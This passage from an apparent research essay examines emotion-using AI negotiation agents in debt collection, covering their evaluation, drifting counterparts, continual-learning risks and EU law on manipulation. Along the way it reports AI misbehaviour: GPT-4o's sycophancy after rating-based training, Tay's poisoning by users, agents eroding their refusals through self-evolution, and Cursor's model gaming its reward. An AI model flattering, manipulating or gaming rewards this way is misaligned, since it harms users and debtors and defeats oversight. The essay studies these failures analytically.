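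Each of these scores comes from 20 scenarios. The 95% interval for the full system is 56.4 to 79.3 against DeepSeek-V3 and 55.5 to 80.0 against GPT-4o, so the identical averages are partly a coincidence. Its lead over the version trained only by imitation could be due to chance against either model. The drop against the small model is too large to be chance, since the reported spread implies an interval of roughly 0 to 27. The full system also scored 65.1 on 100 additional debt scenarios against DeepSeek-V3, which is further evidence that the transfer succeeded.

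These tests changed the model and the task but not how debtors use emotion, because the debtor's instructions called for a neutral tone throughout. In the same paper, trained agents also negotiated debts with one another, and no pairing reached agreement in more than 3 of 20 cases. Two untrained agents agreed in only 1, so training doesn't explain the failures.

Even if the debtor does not change, a trained agent can steer the conversation into situations its training data hardly cover. EmoDistill's training records used randomly chosen emotions, and only 6.5% of the recorded debt-collection turns the researchers checked used the emotion the trained policy would have ranked first.

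### When distress becomes worth faking

None of the developers' tests let counterparts learn about the agent over many conversations. An invented example shows what could happen if they did. Suppose that 20% of debtors are truly distressed and that all of them show it. If nobody else does, a display of distress is certain proof. If d is the share in real distress and f is the share of the others who fake it, the chance that a display is real is

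d / (d + (1 − d)f).

For 1,000 debtors, of whom 200 are in real distress, this gives:

| Share of the others who fake | Debtors showing distress | Chance that a display is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 100% |
| 10% | 280 | 71% |
| 25% | 400 | 50% |
| 50% | 600 | 33% |

A policy trained when nobody faked distress would learn to give extra time to everyone who sounds distressed. If 200 out of 1,000 people need extra time, and half of the other 800 find this out and start faking distress, the policy gives extra time to 600 people, 400 of whom don't need it.

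The company might then harden the policy and refuse everyone who claims distress. At first, one in three of the people it refuses is in real distress. Faking now gains nothing, so the fakers stop, while people in real distress keep asking because they have no choice. From then on, everyone the policy refuses is telling the truth. EQ-Negotiator has a rule that "I'm struggling" counts as anger when the debtor also resists. This works like a policy hardened before anyone has measured how many debtors fake.

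A recession could also produce 600 displays of distress without any faking, if 60% of debtors were really in trouble. Leniency would then be right every time, but a company that only counted displays couldn't tell a recession from mass faking. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) treats this as the problem of detecting which drift a model's own predictions cause. A lender could compare the agent's debtors with a randomly chosen group who deal with staff and get no extra time for sounding distressed. If distress rises equally in both groups, the agent probably isn't the cause. The comparison weakens if debtors in the two groups talk to one another.

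### Retraining on people who respond

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a theory of models that change the people they make predictions about. A prediction is performative if acting on it influences the outcome. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results when the bank uses a model with settings θ. Each round of retraining then picks the model θₜ₊₁ with the smallest average error on data from D(θₜ), the distribution that the previous model produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a smaller average error when each is measured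 on the data it produces.

Suppose 8% of borrowers default when the bank predicts no risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the default rate by 0.2 points because the bank charges more interest. If the bank predicts 8%, 9.6% will default. If it retrains and predicts 9.6%, 9.92% will default, and further rounds approach 10%. At 10%, the prediction is accurate and retraining changes nothing. But the bank's pricing causes 2 of those 10 points, so a stable model can still leave borrowers worse off.

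Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles in this way when the error measure is smooth and strongly convex and the population responds only mildly to a change in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In their simplest example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less. Each retrained model then predicts the opposite of the one before, alternating between 1 and 0 forever.

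The distressed debtors can produce the same pattern. Suppose that leniency gains the creditor 6 points with a truly distressed debtor, who can then keep up the payments, and costs it 4 points with a faker. If p is the chance that a display is real, the average gain is

6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4,

so leniency pays when p is above 40%. Suppose also that debtors learn each month's policy at once, so half of the others fake during a lenient month and nobody fakes during a strict one. Data from a lenient month put p at 33%, so retraining makes the agent strict. Data from that strict month put p at 100%, so retraining makes it lenient again, and the cycle repeats. In every strict month, the agent turns away only people in real distress.

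The agent's policy might stop changing with each retraining if it gave extra time to only some of the debtors who showed distress, chosen at random, so that faking it brought little benefit. But two people in the same trouble could then be treated differently by chance.

The original theory assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same population. It therefore leaves out people who grow used to a sad message and react less to it each time. A later review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes extensions that come closer to covering this. One allows people to lose trust after inaccurate predictions, which changes how strongly later predictions affect them. Another covers several learners that retrain at the same time, as when a debtor deals with agents from three lenders. In both cases, retraining still settles under suitable limits on how strongly people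 respond.

Stability can also be a bad sign. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, warns that methods aiming for stability may favour models under which the data vary less, which can increase bias. For example, a collector's data would be very steady if it had taught its debtors never to mention hardship.

### How fast an agent would have to adapt

Change that doesn't depend on the agent is easier to analyse. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) studies a decision-maker that repeatedly picks one of several options whose average rewards drift, and sees only the reward of the option it picked. An agent that picks one of seven emotions for each conversation faces roughly this problem.

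They measure performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with an oracle that always picks the option that is best at that moment. The smallest regret that any policy can guarantee in the worst case grows in proportion to

(K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

apart from a factor that depends only weakly on K. Here K is the number of options and T is the number of decisions. V is the variation budget, a limit on how much the rewards change in total. To calculate the variation, one takes the largest change in any option's average reward at each step, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds these changes up. A budget of 1 would allow one emotion to go from the best possible reward to the worst once, or ten changes of 0.1.

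Dividing by T shows that the average loss per decision is proportional to (K × V / T)^(1/3). If V, the total amount counterparts change, is fixed, this loss shrinks as conversations accumulate, so an adaptive agent can keep up. If V grows in proportion to T, no method can make the average loss shrink. The loss therefore depends on how much counterparts change per conversation, and a lender that makes a million calls a month could follow a change that a lender making a thousand could not.

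A fixed policy can do much worse than the bound. Suppose that showing anger earns 0.2 more than staying calm for half the year and 0.2 less for the other half. An agent that always shows anger, or always stays calm, earns an average of 0.1 less per conversation than one that makes the better choice in each half, no matter how many conversations it has.

An agent that learns has to decide how much of the past to forget. Old conversations make its estimates less noisy, but they may describe people who no longer behave that way. The method that Besbes and colleagues propose discards everything and starts again after a number of decisions close to

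(K log K)^(1/3) × (T / V)^(2/3).

With seven emotions and 100,000 conversations, this means restarting about every 5,100 conversations for a budget of 1 and about every 1,300 for a budget of 8. Eight times as much change calls for restarting four times as often and still doubles the guaranteed loss per conversation. In simulations with two options and a fixed budget, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67.

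*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that an agent can match the regret rate of restarting by using only recent observations or by giving older ones less weight. But all these methods require the agent to keep experimenting. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that even when rewards contain little noise, the decision-maker must keep checking options that may have improved while nobody was trying them. For a debt collector, that could mean showing anger to some debtors just to confirm that it still doesn't work, and the regret formula doesn't count the harm to those debtors.

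The restart interval also depends on V, which nobody knows in advance. Zhang found that a single policy can't perform as well at every level of change as policies that are given the level in advance. These results concern the worst case, so real counterparts may be easier to follow. The bound also assumes that the agent's choices don't affect how rewards drift, so it fits a recession better than debtors who learn to fake distress.

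### How success depends on the opponents

Large tournaments between AI negotiators show how a style performs against many opponents. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) organised a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Every agent faced every other, in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

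Agents instructed to be warm reached agreement more often. In the rental and job negotiations, where each side could concede on one issue to gain on another, they also earned more points overall. But among completed deals, warm agents claimed less value and dominant agents claimed more. Warmth helped by preventing failed talks, which suggests that its advantage depends on how readily opponents walk away.

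Suppose a warm agent earns 40 points per deal and a dominant one earns 55. Against opponents who leave quickly, the warm agent might close 80% of its negotiations and the dominant one 40%, so they would average 32 and 22 points per negotiation. Against opponents who nearly always agree, they might close 95% and 90%, and the dominant agent would do better, averaging 49.5 points to the warm agent's 38. These numbers are invented but consistent with the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found.

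The competition can't show how much the ranking would change with other opponents. Vaccaro and colleagues chose the number of negotiations so that the same agent would win at least 95% of simulated repeats, but those repeats drew on results against the same opponents. The 95% figure therefore reflects only how much the win depended on chance.

The length of a relationship also matters. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes evolutionary tournaments in which language models could cooperate or defect over repeated rounds, and more successful strategies spread. A stable mix emerged among the more advanced models when games had a 25% chance of ending after each round, but defection thrived when the chance was 75%. A collector's cooperative policy might likewise suit debtors who expect to talk to it every month and fail with those who expect a single call.

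The clearest evidence that opponents matter comes from a simulated freight market in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026). Nine kinds of negotiating program acted as shippers and carriers, and none learned during the tournament. Each shipper negotiated with every carrier at once. A matching procedure then paired shippers with carriers, with shippers preferring the cheapest agreed price and carriers the highest, so an agent could reach a deal and still lose it to a rival.

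One program had learned to negotiate only in isolated conversations. Its policy stayed the same throughout, and only the competition around it changed. As a carrier, it beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce, it ended up with a shipper in 16% of negotiations, down from 62%. That condition had seven shippers for nine carriers, so the average carrier could still have been matched up to 78% of the time.

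A second program had trained against realistic competitors, which kept its match rate above 91% in every condition. As a shipper, however, it earned less than all eight rivals in two of the three conditions. The researchers traced this to an engineering fault, a mismatch between the input values it received in training and in the tournament. No program led in every role and condition. None of them used emotion, so the results show how much a fixed negotiating policy's performance can depend on the market, but not how an emotional policy would fare.

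### The case for simple, predictable policies

More adaptation isn't necessarily better. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues cite research by de Jonge on MiCRO, a negotiating strategy that neither learns nor tries to model its opponent. It outperformed the strongest agents from four editions of an international competition for automated negotiators. MiCRO exploited regularities in the competition's rather simple tasks, so it might not do as well elsewhere. Still, many sophisticated agents that adapted to their opponents gained less from doing so than MiCRO did from a simple rule.

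A fixed policy also loses little when average rewards barely change. Suppose it starts with the best emotion and no emotion's average reward ever moves more than 0.02 from its starting value. The chosen emotion's average can then fall by at most 0.02 and another's can rise by at most 0.02, so the policy never loses more than 0.04 per conversation on average. An adaptive agent could easily lose more than that by experimenting.

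Simple policies are also easier to audit. An auditor can read a short rule and test the exact version that customers will encounter. The result stays valid for that version, although the rule's effects may change if the customers do. With a learned matrix, the auditor has to work out why the agent should move from neutral to sadness with a probability of 0.964. If the agent keeps learning, the version the auditor tested may no longer be the one in use.

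But a predictable rule protects a company only if it depends on something hard to fake. "Give an extra month to anyone who sounds desperate" is short and easy to audit, but it is also easy to exploit. If the rule grants extra time on the basis of a bank statement, debtors have much less reason to act distressed, and the agent can be kind to everyone without changing the terms. This rule would also have kept working in the example where half of the other debtors started to fake distress, as long as few of them forged documents.

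Such a rule can still harm the people it should help. Someone in severe distress may be the least able to find a bank statement by Friday, and an income limit set before a recession may exclude people who need help after it. A lender could instead give every customer one extra month to pay each year, on request and without proof. Debtors would gain nothing by sounding distressed, and the lender could calculate its maximum cost in advance.

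## Learning during deployment and its own hazards

An agent can use a rule about bank statements to decide who gets extra time, but not to choose its tone. The EmoDebt paper proposes handling changing counterparts through continual learning, in which the agent keeps updating from real interactions. An agent can do this in several ways, some of which make mistakes much easier to undo than others.

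### What the agent stores

The simplest way for an agent to learn during deployment is to keep the conversation in the text that the language model reads before each reply. If a debtor objects to a joke, the next message can be more serious. The agent loses what it learned when the conversation ends, unless the program saves notes and adds them to later conversations. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents of this general kind, which learn from feedback during use while the model's weights stay frozen.

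An agent can also track what type of counterpart it faces. Suppose that 20% of debtors are stalling, and that they are three times as likely as other debtors to send a certain kind of reply. The odds that a debtor is stalling start at 1 to 4. After two such replies, the odds are nine times as high, at 9 to 4, which is a probability of 69%. EQ-Negotiator's hidden Markov model works this way, but tracks modes of negotiation rather than types of debtor. The agent can recognise only the types its designers defined.

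A system with several fixed advisers, each recommending an emotion, can learn which of them to rely on. It stores one weight per adviser and can change strategy quickly, but it can't go beyond what the advisers recommend.

Updating the language model's own weights can change almost anything about the agent, including its wording. The influence of one conversation spreads across many weights, so a company can't easily remove a single bad lesson, though it can restore an earlier copy of the model. Some systems freeze the model and train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the company can detach.

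| Method | What the agent stores | How fast it adapts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Text or notes | From the next message | Delete the text |
| Tracking the counterpart's type | A probability for each type | Within a few messages | Reset the probabilities |
| Reweighting advisers | A weight for each adviser | Within a few turns or negotiations | Reset the weights |
| Updating the model | Changes to millions or billions of weights | After a batch of conversations | Restore an earlier copy or detach the adapter |

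### How EmoMAS learns

EmoMAS reweights the three policies it combines: the payoff table, the reward-trained table and the coherence policy, which rates how plausible, appropriate and strategically useful each emotion would be. All three act as advisers at each turn, and the system scores each recommended emotion e by

Score(e) = w₁c₁(e) + w₂c₂(e) + w₃c₃(e),

where wᵢ is the weight of adviser i and cᵢ(e) is that adviser's confidence in the emotion. The agent shows the emotion with the highest score. Each adviser's new weight is proportional to its old weight times a likelihood, as in Bayes' rule.

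Long and colleagues say that this likelihood measures how well an adviser's predictions match the outcome of the negotiation. But the outcome isn't known until the talks end, and until then an adviser gains weight for recommending the emotion that the system chose. Suppose three advisers start with equal weights, two recommend neutral, one recommends sadness, and the system chooses neutral. If the likelihood is 0.8 for the two that agreed and 0.2 for the third, the third adviser's weight falls from 33% to 11%, and to 3% after another such turn. This happens whatever the counterpart says, so within a conversation the weights can settle on the majority view without any evidence that it works on this person. A separate update after a successful negotiation does use the result.

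The reward-trained table, or reward adviser, learns from results, but a 15-turn negotiation can update at most 15 of its 2,744 entries. Updating every entry once would take at least 183 such negotiations. Each test setting had only 100 scenarios, which could update at most 55% of the table.

Far fewer entries may change in practice. If the reward arrives only when the talks end and every entry starts at zero, a first success changes only the entry for the last turn. Earlier entries stay at zero because their immediate reward and the value of the next state are both zero when they are updated. A second success through the same states would also change the entry for the turn before the last.

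Learning is also jumpy. The adviser picks emotion a with probability

exp(Q(s, a) / 0.1) / Σ exp(Q(s, b) / 0.1),

where the sum covers all seven emotions b. Dividing by 0.1 magnifies small differences. If every entry is zero, each emotion has a 14% chance. One reward of 1, with no value from the next state, raises the entry to 0.1 and the chance to 31%:

| Rewards of 1 for the same emotion in the same state | Value in the table | Chance of showing it again |
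|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.271 | 71% |

A single reward of −1 would cut the chance from 14% to 6%, so in a rarely visited state the agent's behaviour could depend on two or three people. It could also depend on luck, because EmoMAS actually starts from random values near zero, drawn from N(0, 0.01) according to the paper. If 0.01 is the variance, a typical starting value is about as far from zero as a reward of 1 would move it.

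### Whether the learning helped

The whole system coped better with difficult patients in surgery scheduling than an agent without an emotional policy did. These are the agreement rates with GPT-4o-mini on both sides:

| Counterpart's behaviour | Surgery: plain agent | Surgery: reward adviser alone | Surgery: EmoMAS | Bedtime: plain agent | Bedtime: EmoMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86% | 40% | 84% | 60% | 75% |
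| Pressure | 20% | 42% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Playing the victim | 58% | 28% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Threats | 70% | 64% | 80% | 76% | 75% |

With 100 negotiations per setting, the 30-point gain against patients who applied pressure is too large to be due to chance, but the gains of 12 points against those who played the victim and 10 points against those who made threats could be due to chance. There was no gain with ordinary patients, and the reward adviser alone did much worse than the plain agent.

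These results don't isolate the effect of learning. Long and colleagues did not test three advisers with fixed, equal weights, which might have done just as well. They did test a version in which a language model chose among the advisers' suggestions without Bayesian weights. When negotiating with ordinary counterparts, the Bayesian version reached agreement more often than this one in surgery (84% versus 80%) and disaster rescue (65% versus 56%), equally often in debt, and less often in bedtime negotiations (75% versus 80%). A direct test of learning would compare early negotiations with later ones, or a learning system with a frozen copy of itself.

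### Methods for updating language models

Work on continual learning has long focused on catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data makes a model worse at what it could already do. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) groups the classical remedies into four families. Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. Gradient-based methods adjust each update so that it interferes less with those tasks, and isolation methods give new tasks their own weights. In all four, limiting how much the model changes also limits how much it learns.

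*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), by researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere, compared eight recent methods on the same model, Qwen3-8B. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the best version, raised accuracy on financial questions by almost 40 points. The model lost nearly all of that gain when it moved on to biology.

Self-distillation trains the model on new examples while holding it close to its own earlier answers. It was the only method tested that finished at or above its starting level on all three unrelated tasks. But it did badly when facts changed. After the model was trained on monthly changes to Wikipedia, its score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

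GRPO, a method that learns from rewards, handled the changed facts better. It then lost accuracy when predicting share prices from company filings, where the reward was mostly noise. Self-distillation did well there, reaching about 62% on years it hadn't yet been trained on.

Debt collection combines these difficulties. A recession can suddenly change which reply is right, and repayment is a noisy reward, since a debtor may pay today only because their salary arrived. GRPO also compares several attempts at the same task, but a collector can't repeat the same conversation with the same debtor.

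*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin et al., 2026) describes a prototype that learns from one attempt at each situation. It stores recent conversations, trains an adapter on them in the background and loads the new version while the agent stays in use. In the test, the agent had to follow complicated rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them, adapting as the agent improved. The untrained agent succeeded 27.2% of the time. Giving it examples of past conversations to read did not help (24.1%), but the best training method raised its success rate to 75.2% and caused about half as much forgetting as the examples did.

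This experiment shows that learning in use does not have to erode safeguards. However, its reward depended directly on whether the agent had kept to its rules, whereas a debt collector's reward would usually depend on whether the debtor paid. The experiment also used only 100 scenarios and one model. With one of the training methods, keeping stored conversations available for reuse for longer improved results up to 25 updates, but training collapsed at 50.

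*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the agent's reward from the user's next message. A judge model uses that message to score the agent's previous reply +1, −1 or 0. For example, it treats a repeated question as a sign of dissatisfaction. If the message contains a correction, the judge also turns it into a hint for training. In simulations, the agent adapted to each user's preferences within about 10 sessions. The method suits an assistant whose user knows what they want, but a debtor who writes "Fine, I'll pay" might be satisfied or frightened, and a judge could score the agent's reply +1 in either case.

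Live updating is already in commercial use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison with the previous version, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

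The best-documented failure of learning from users involved a batch update rather than an agent that learned live. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, combined several changes to its use of feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500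 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI believes that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose flattery loses 2 points on the main reward and gains 5 on user ratings, and that ratings make up a share w of the total. Flattery pays when

5w > 2(1 − w),

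or when w is above about 29%. If three changes each raise the share by 10 points, each is harmless on its own, but together they make flattery the winning policy.

OpenAI reviewed the update before release. The update did well in automated tests, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI released the update based on the trial despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

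Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that helped train the model. A model trained to win approval should get good ratings whether or not its answers are good for people. Similarly, a collector trained to get fast repayment would pass a trial that counted fast repayments, whatever methods it used to get them.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain. The explanation does fit simulations by Williams and colleagues, in which chatbots trained on user ratings learned to encourage harmful habits.

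### Good ratings for bad decisions

An agent can learn the wrong lesson from records of its past actions alone. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave seven language models records of past actions and the ratings they had earned, then a new request in sales, customer service, medicine or finance. In 71.8% of cases on average, the models chose an action that had earned high ratings but was bad for the user or the company. They never did this without the records. In one case, a medical agent told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply, because reassurance had earned good ratings before.

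The researchers wrote these records themselves, so the result shows how models respond to misleading success, not how often it occurs. They also let a customer service agent build its own record over 100 simulated conversations. Its behaviour stayed stable for the first 50. The agent then granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. A debt collector's agent might similarly conclude that guilt works if one debtor happened to pay right after a message meant to cause it.

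Cursor's model learned to avoid bad scores in two ways. The company discarded examples that contained invalid requests to a software tool, so the model learned to make such requests when it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems by changing the reward. A debt-collection agent graded only on completed calls could similarly learn to provoke difficult debtors into hanging up.

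Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such cheating easier to notice, because real users complain when the product gets worse. This is plausible for programmers, who pay for the tool and can judge its work, but less plausible for debtors, who can't choose another collector and whose complaints may not affect the reward.

### Deliberate poisoning

Users can also teach an agent bad behaviour on purpose. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot whose replies drew on its interactions with users. Some users set out to make it offensive, and Microsoft shut it down within a day. The company's head of research apologised for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016).

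Tay's failure was public and obvious, but poisoning can be much harder to see. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one ordinary user's ratings, when used in further training, could change what small open models told everyone, although the results were mixed when the models answered in their own words.

Debtors have a stronger motive than Twitter users did, because a more lenient agent would save them money. A group of them could reward leniency with quick promises to pay and punish firmness with silence. The company would struggle to distinguish this from a real change in what works. Rivals or fraudsters might have other aims, such as getting the agent to trust a false story.

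Keeping what the agent learns from each debtor separate limits the damage, since a debtor who misleads the agent then affects only their own conversations. It also gives up much of the benefit of learning, because the agent can't apply what it learned from one debtor to the next.

### Forgotten safeguards and untested versions

An agent can lose safeguards without anyone attacking it. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent summarise strategies from ordinary programming tasks over three rounds and then gave it harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its weights had not changed. The share of harmful requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

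Models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves also became less safe, even when the data contained nothing harmful. This decline was gradual, unlike the customer service agent's collapse. A computer-use agent stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. These experiments used older models and didn't involve emotional policies, but a debt collection agent could face the same problem. If its ban on threatening frightened people exists only in its weights, training it for faster repayment could weaken that ban.

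Each update also moves the agent further from the version someone tested. If a company releases a new version every five hours, the model being audited will be 33 versions old by the end of a week-long audit. If every customer has their own notes or adapter, there may be as many versions as customers.

An agent can also drift far from its original behavior even if every update passes a safety test. Suppose a company rejects any update that lowers its agent's safety score by more than 1 point compared with the previous version. If each update lowers the score by half a point, all of them pass, and after 40 updates the score has fallen by 20 points. The company would catch the decline only by comparing each version with the one it first approved.

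### Safeguards with some evidence behind them

Reviewing updates in batches gives a company time to stop a bad one. Before each release, Cursor runs regression tests to check that the new version hasn't become worse. Yet it found at least one of its two reward problems by monitoring the model in use, and OpenAI's review did not stop the GPT-4o update. A review's value depends on whether it measures something other than the reward. For a collector, that could mean having people read conversations with frightened debtors, regardless of the repayment figures.

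Repeating safety tests while an agent learns can reveal a sudden failure. Shao and colleagues found the collapse at round 60 by testing their customer service agent every 10 rounds. Each test had only 10 queries, enough to detect a large failure but not a small one. If an agent behaves badly in 10% of cases, a test of 10 queries will miss the problem 35% of the time. With 100 queries, the chance of missing it falls below 1 in 30,000. Frequent tests also produce false alarms. If a test wrongly rejects 1% of good versions, a company that releases four versions a day would get about 15 false alarms a year.

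The Berkeley comparison offers a measure of forgetting that a company could apply to safeguards. After K stages of training, it averages

(score on task k after the last stage) − (score on task k just after learning it)

over all the earlier tasks. A negative result means the model has forgotten something. A company could include "does not threaten a frightened debtor" among the tasks. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* used the measure for skills and knowledge, so this use of it is a proposal.

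Simple repairs helped only partly. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and not as rules, and added a safety reminder to an automatically optimised workflow:

| What changed over time | Measure | Before learning | After learning | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding tasks | Refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Record of past ratings | Chose a harmful action | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
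| Optimised workflow | Refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. On this evidence, preventing a model from learning unsafe behavior is safer than relying on correcting it later.

Rollback worked for GPT-4o once OpenAI recognised the problem. Changing the standing instructions was faster and limited the harm during the full rollback. Rolling back EmoMAS would be simpler still, since the company would only have to restore the advisers' weights and a table of 2,744 numbers.

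Restoring the old version doesn't undo what the new one did. People may have acted on the bad advice, and debtors may have agreed to payments they can't afford. A lender would need to record which version was used in each conversation, so that it could find and reopen the affected agreements. The agent's notes also need to be rolled back separately, because a restored model that reads the same bad notes may repeat the behaviour.

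### Fixed limits and rewards for later welfare

A fixed limit, such as a ban on showing anger, is separate from the part of the system that learns. In EmoMAS, a program could apply the ban before it compares the advisers' scores. The EmoMAS experiments did not include such a limit, so they don't show how many agreements it would prevent.

The limit would control the chosen label, but some messages would still express a different emotion. When survivors in the disaster tests used pressure, a judge model found that EmoMAS expressed its chosen emotion 95.6% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 89.5% with the much smaller Qwen-1.5B. If the company also trains the model that writes the messages, that model could learn to sound angry under the label "neutral". A second check on the finished message would help, as long as the company doesn't use that checker in training.

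Limiting the size of each update would reduce the jumps in EmoMAS's table. A company could, for example, require 50 conversations from different people before an entry affects the agent's behaviour. This would make the agent harder to poison and less dependent on luck, but the table's 2,744 entries would need at least 137,200 updates before all of them came into use. A smaller table would need fewer updates, but the agent would treat more situations alike.

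The most direct way to discourage an agent from pleasing or pressuring people is to reward it based on how they fare later. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, but it did not report testing such a reward in its first account of the episode. People may also stay satisfied with a chatbot that encourages a bad decision, so satisfaction is an imperfect measure of welfare. For a debtor, a better measure might be whether they kept up their payments for six months without missing rent or taking out another loan.

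Such a reward arrives late. A company that updated its agent every five hours would make about 876 updates before it had the first six-month result. It could update less often, but the agent would then respond more slowly to a recession. The result would also be noisy, because illness or a new job affects a debtor's finances more than the tone of one conversation does. GRPO lost accuracy when rewards were noisy in the share-price test, so a welfare reward might need a steadier method, such as self-distillation, and many more conversations.

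A company could instead use the two kinds of evidence for different purposes. The agent would learn quickly about harmless matters, such as whether a customer prefers short messages, while decisions about guilt, fear or sympathy would wait for the six-month results and a human review. The weak point of this proposal is deciding which matters are harmless. Shorter messages might raise repayments because they leave out the offer of hardship help, so the company would need to check what information even the fast updates had removed.

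## What the law forbids and requires

Suppose a company collects debts with an agent like EmoDebt's that learned in training to shift from neutral to sad because debtors then agree to pay sooner. Neither EU nor US law forbids software from expressing sadness as such. Whether the company breaks the law depends on who owes the money, what the agent claims while it sounds sad, and how badly off the debtor is afterwards.

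### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a), the ban on manipulation, applies only if four conditions hold together:

- Someone sells the system, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
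- The resulting decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The sad collector clearly meets the first condition and probably the second. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, count a technique as manipulative if its design or objective aim is to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. No human has to intend this, and one example in the guidelines is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn approval in training. The company therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that a search program picked the sadness. The guidelines exempt incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions, but the collector's display is hardly incidental, because training selected it for its effect on debtors.

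The third condition is harder to prove. A regulator would have to show that the agent's expressions of sadness can lead debtors to accept terms they would otherwise refuse. This is usually judged by the effect on the average person in the group the system targets, though the guidelines let a regulator consider particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised. The best evidence would come from testing the same agent with and without the sadness on similar debtors. EmoDebt's published results don't include such a test with people.

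Most cases would fail on the requirement of significant harm. Under the guidelines, significance depends on how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A debtor who pays a week early and manages without the money has not suffered significant harm, but one who agrees to pay two months early and then can't pay the rent may have. The effect on each person must be significant however many are affected, so a company that took a little from each of a million debtors could fall outside the ban.

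Lawful persuasion, which can appeal to emotions as well as reason, is also outside the ban. According to the European Commission, persuasion is open about the system's objectives, gives accurate information and leaves people able to weigh it. A debt collector can therefore lawfully frighten a debtor with a truthful warning of a court claim. The guidelines' example of manipulation is a system that secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. An agent that secretly infers emotions to choose when to sound sad is closer to this example than to the collector's warning.

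### Vulnerable debtors and lonely users

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only where there is also a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but a regulator doesn't have to show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The European Commission accepts that temporary conditions such as unemployment and over-indebtedness may count as a specific social or economic situation. Many of a debt collector's customers could therefore count as vulnerable, although one missed payment doesn't make a person over-indebted.

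Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under the vulnerability ban, because anyone can experience it. A companion app that exploits a lonely adult can break only the general ban on manipulation, which has an extra condition. If the user is 15, the vulnerability ban applies because of the user's age.

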